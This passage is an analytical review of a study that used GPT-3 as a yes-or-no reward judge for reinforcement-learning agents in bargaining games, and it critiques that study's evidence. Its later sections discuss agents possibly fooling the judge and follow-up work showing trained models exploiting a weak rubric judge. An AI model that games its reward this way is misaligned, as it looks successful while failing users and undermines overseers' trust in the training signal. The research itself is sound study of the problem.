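2. The system joins four pieces of text into a prompt. ρ₁ describes the task, ρ₂ holds the user's examples or description, ρ₃ is the account of the episode, and ρ₄ asks whether the behaviour in ρ₃ meets the objective in ρ₂.
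3. The LLM completes the prompt.
4. A parser, g, looks for "Yes" or "No" in the answer and converts it to 1 or 0.
5. The agent updates its policy with that number as the reward.

In symbols, with + meaning that the texts are joined end to end,

r = g(LLM(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + ρ₄))

The LLM was a version of GPT-3, which the researchers didn't train further. Its answer replaces the game's own score, so an agent meant to be versatile earns a reward of 1 for being versatile, no matter how bad the deal is. In a sample negotiation over the book, hat and balls described earlier, the versatile agent accepted the wasteful 2–7 deal.

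The researchers ran the full loop only in Deal or No Deal. Their budget for GPT-3 queries was too small to do this in the two simpler games, so they collected the model's answers in advance and reused them.

For most of the experiments, Kwon and colleagues wrote down a rule as the user's "true" objective and used it only for checking. Labelling accuracy is how often the predicted reward matched this rule during training. Agent accuracy is how often the trained agent's behaviour satisfied it. The averages were:

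| Game | Labels: baseline | Labels: LLM | Agent: baseline | Agent: LLM | Agent: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 67% | 91% | 67% | 90% | 100% |
| Matrix games | 19% | 61% | 54% | 88% | 100% |
| Deal or No Deal | 50% | 90% | 33% | 80% | 84% |

In the matrix games, the baseline was the same LLM with no objective in its prompt. In the other two games, it was a small classifier trained on the same examples with supervised learning. The paper's headline improvement of 35% is the average gap in agent accuracy across the three rows, in percentage points.

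### The Ultimatum Game

In the Ultimatum Game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. People often reject unfair offers, although a responder who cared only about money would accept any offer. The researchers trained an agent to play the responder for several imaginary users. One rejected any share below 30%, another rejected any share below 60%, and a third rejected everything except an even split.

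The one-example prompt for the 30% user starts with the rules and a pot of $10. In the example, the proposer offered to keep $9.78 and give the responder $0.22, and the responder rejected the offer. The prompt defines a desirable outcome as one in which the responder punishes the proposer's selfishness, and labels this outcome desirable because "P2 receives $0.22 < $3 so P2 should reject this offer." It then presents a new offer of $9.21 and $0.79, also rejected, and leaves GPT-3 to complete the reasoning about whether that outcome was desirable. Because $0.79 is below $3, the correct answer is yes, and rejecting earns a reward of 1.

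With ten examples and no explanations, GPT-3 and the classifier did about equally well. With one explained example, GPT-3 stayed accurate while the classifier got worse. Without the explanation, GPT-3's labelling accuracy fell by an average of 31.67 points and agent accuracy by 28.8 points.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the explanation reveals the rule. It mentions $3, which is 30% of the pot, although Kwon and colleagues write that the prompt doesn't explicitly mention the true objective. The classifier wasn't given the $3 figure, and no method can find a threshold from one labelled split. The researchers say they left the explanation out because the classifier accepts only non-text inputs, and they present learning from explanations as the LLM's advantage. That is a real advantage, but the experiment shows that GPT-3 can apply a rule the user states, not that it can work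 out a preference from one example. The paper motivates the game with users who can't name their exact cut-off, but a user who could write this explanation could have a programmer put the cut-off in a one-line reward function.

The researchers also gave the classifier an advantage by keeping whichever version of it scored best on the same 50 offers they used for the test.

### Matrix games

The second test used no examples at all. In a matrix game, two players each choose one of two actions, which gives four possible outcomes. The researchers used four standard games and four objectives: the highest total reward, equal rewards, Rawlsian fairness (making the worse-off player's reward as high as possible) and Pareto-optimality. These are the correct answers for Chicken, with the payoffs from the paper's prompt:

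| Rewards (player 1, player 2) | Highest total? | Equal? | Rawlsian? | Pareto-optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1, 3 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 3, 1 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 0, 0 | No | Yes | No | No |

The prompt listed the outcomes without naming the game and included a question about which ones met the objective. It also contained an instruction to think step by step and the start of a definition, such as "Total welfare is", for GPT-3 to finish. GPT-3 completed three of the definitions correctly and got Rawlsian fairness partly right.

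Naming the objective raised labelling accuracy by 48 points on average. When the researchers scrambled which actions led to which rewards, the gain was still 36 points. They suspected that GPT-3 had seen the standard versions of these games in its training data, which would explain part of the 48-point gain.

The baseline was easy to beat. For it, the researchers asked the model only which options the players should select, and its answers were close to random guesses, sometimes with invented payoffs. The researchers had also tuned their prompt wording on Battle of the Sexes, one of the four games in the test. They counted an answer as correct if it included no wrong outcomes, even if it left out some right ones.

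Agents trained on GPT-3's answers were always right for total reward and equality, and right 75% of the time for the other two objectives. The task was easy for reinforcement learning because the agent chose both players' actions at once and only had to find, among four outcomes, one that GPT-3 had approved. It could also satisfy the equality objective by choosing 0, 0, an outcome nobody would want.

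### Bargaining in a chosen style

Deal or No Deal was the hardest test, since GPT-3 had to judge a whole negotiation. Alice and Bob again exchanged proposals instead of sentences, but this time Bob stayed fixed throughout. The researchers trained Alice in four styles, each with its own true rule:

| Style | True rule for Alice | Average lead over Bob | Unique moves | Deals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
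| Versatile | Never makes the same proposal twice | 0.17 points | 99% | 98% |
| Push-over | Gets fewer points than Bob | −2.95 points | 82% | 100% |
| Competitive | Gets more points than Bob | 2.92 points | 74% | 88% |
| Stubborn | Keeps making the same proposal | 1.36 points | 52% | 82% |

The figures come from agents trained with GPT-3's rewards, and they show that the styles differed. The "stubborn" style is much the same as the badgering that Kwon's 2021 method was designed to prevent, but here a user might ask for it. In one sample negotiation, the stubborn agent proposed the same division five times and ended up with nothing.

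Each prompt contained three earlier negotiations, each with a yes-or-no answer and a short explanation. Agents trained this way were on average 46 points more accurate than those trained with the classifier, and 4 points less accurate than those trained on the true rule. Kwon and colleagues estimated that the classifier would need hundreds more labelled negotiations to match GPT-3's labelling accuracy.

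The method needed far fewer labels, but its success again depended heavily on the explanations. The researchers say they gave GPT-3 examples of each style but no definitions. In the prompt for "stubborn", however, the explanation for the positive example is that Alice "repeatedly suggested the same proposal", which is almost exactly the true rule.

The researchers' own test of different prompts, which covered only the stubborn style, supports this. The original prompt had a labelling accuracy of 97%. Replacing "stubborn" with "headstrong", "obstinate" or the rare word "froward" gave an average of 91%. Using different negotiations as examples gave 93%, even though some sets contained only positive or only negative examples. Changing or removing the explanations lowered the average to 79%. All of these results were better than the classifier's 58%. The researchers conclude that the method is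 quite robust, but note that the quality of the explanation seems to matter most.

All the true rules in the three games are also simple enough to check with a few lines of code. The researchers needed such rules to measure accuracy, because they couldn't score labels against an objective that nobody had written down. But the method is meant for objectives that people can't easily write down, and these tests don't show how well it handles them.

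### A pilot with ten users

In the pilot study, ten people each chose a negotiating style, either one of the four or one of their own, such as "polite" or "ambitious". They didn't know how the researchers had defined the styles. Each person looked at ten negotiations by an agent with no particular style and picked three as examples. For each example, they answered yes or no to whether the agent showed the chosen style and wrote a short explanation. The researchers trained one agent with these examples and another with the answers reversed. The participants then watched both agents in ten new negotiations and rated how well each agent fitted the chosen style, from 1 to 5.

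The agent with the right style scored 3.72 on average, and the agent with the opposite style scored 1.56 (p < 0.001). Reversing the answers is a sensible control because it shows that the users' own labels changed the agents' behaviour recognisably. But it also exaggerates the benefit, since an agent trained to do the opposite of what someone wants should score badly. The study didn't include a neutral agent for comparison, although the researchers already had one, which had produced the example negotiations. If that agent had scored 3, the users' labels would have improved the score by less than a point. Kwon and colleagues call the study a pilot and planned a larger one.

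### Can an agent fool the judge?

An agent might learn to get a "yes" from the LLM without behaving as the user wants, but the paper doesn't test for this. In the Ultimatum Game and the matrix games, the agent had only two or four actions, so it had almost nothing to discover. The agents in the Ultimatum Game did learn GPT-3's mistakes, since their accuracy closely followed its labelling accuracy, but they couldn't search for new ones.

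Deal or No Deal gave the agent more room, since a negotiation could last up to 100 moves. However, training was only one pass through 250 sets of items and values. The small gap between agents trained with GPT-3 and those trained on the true rule suggests that the agents did little to exploit the judge in that time, but it is weak evidence about longer training. The researchers also report labelling accuracy as an average over training, which would not show whether the judge started well and became less reliable as the agent changed.

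A side experiment with GPT-2, a much smaller model, is more worrying. GPT-2's labelling accuracy was 15 points below GPT-3's, but its agents were 49 points less accurate. Based on the averages above, GPT-2 labelled about 75% of negotiations correctly, while its agents were right only about 31% of the time. The classifier was much less accurate than GPT-2 at labelling, yet its agents were slightly better. The GPT-2 agents may have found behaviour that GPT-2 wrongly rewarded, or GPT-2 may have rewarded the right behaviour too rarely for them to learn it. Something like the second happened to the classifier with the versatile style. It labelled 96% of negotiations as not versatile, which was usually correct because most weren't, but the agent then got almost no reward for the ones that were. The paper doesn't break down GPT-2's errors, so it isn't clear which explanation is right. Under either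 one, a model's average labelling accuracy is a poor guide to how well an agent trained on its labels will perform.

The researchers mention reward hacking in their results only in connection with the true reward. They write that an agent trained on GPT-3's labels can beat one trained on the true rule "due to reward hacking or stochasticity", and give the example of competitive agents that ended more negotiations without a deal. But a failed negotiation earns nothing under the competitive rule, so it seems more likely that these agents bargained too hard than that they exploited their reward.

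Kwon and colleagues listed binary rewards as a limitation. Because the LLM answers only yes or no, an agent that narrowly misses the objective gets the same 0 as one that ignores it, and can't learn from the reward that it is getting closer. They proposed using the probabilities the LLM assigns to its possible answers as a graded reward. They also hoped to use models that accept images, so that users could apply the method to situations that are hard to describe in text.

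### Reward code, rubrics and gamed judges

*The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree* (2024), a survey, calls Kwon's paper the first study to use LLMs to design rewards for RL agents. Two papers from later in 2023 cite Kwon's but have the LLM write the reward function as code instead. In *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), including Sadigh again, object that judging every episode takes too many LLM queries, a problem Kwon's team had also met. Their system used GPT-4 to turn an instruction into settings for a reward function. It handled 90% of 17 simulated robot tasks, compared with 50% for a system that combined ready-made movements. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write whole reward programs, trained agents on them and had GPT-4 improve the best one. The resulting rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. Ma and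 colleagues group Kwon's method with other earlier ones and complain that most of these produce only numbers that nobody can interpret. But Eureka's main method needs a numerical measure of success to choose between programs, which a user who wants a "versatile" negotiator doesn't have.

LLM judges have since become a common source of reward for training LLMs. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the judge a rubric, a checklist of 7 to 20 items written for each question. In one version, the reward was the weighted share of items the answer satisfied, whereas Kwon's method scored answers all or nothing. In the best version, the judge saw the whole checklist and gave a single rating. Models trained this way scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, than models trained on a judge's rating without a checklist. Gunjal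 and colleagues present their method as an extension of training on questions with checkable answers, so its resemblance to Kwon's method isn't evidence of influence.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) ran the test missing from Kwon's paper in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models against one judge and used three stronger judges to check its decisions during training. When the training judge was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal's team had also used, the reward kept rising while the stronger judges' scores levelled off. In medicine, the share of newly credited checklist items that all three stronger judges rejected rose from 39% to 65%. A better training judge kept this share between 15% and 21%. Even then, judges without a checklist preferred the model as it was before training, and training made answers more complete but less accurate and less concise.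 As a partial remedy, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random selection of checklist items at each training step so that the model can't keep exploiting the same ones.
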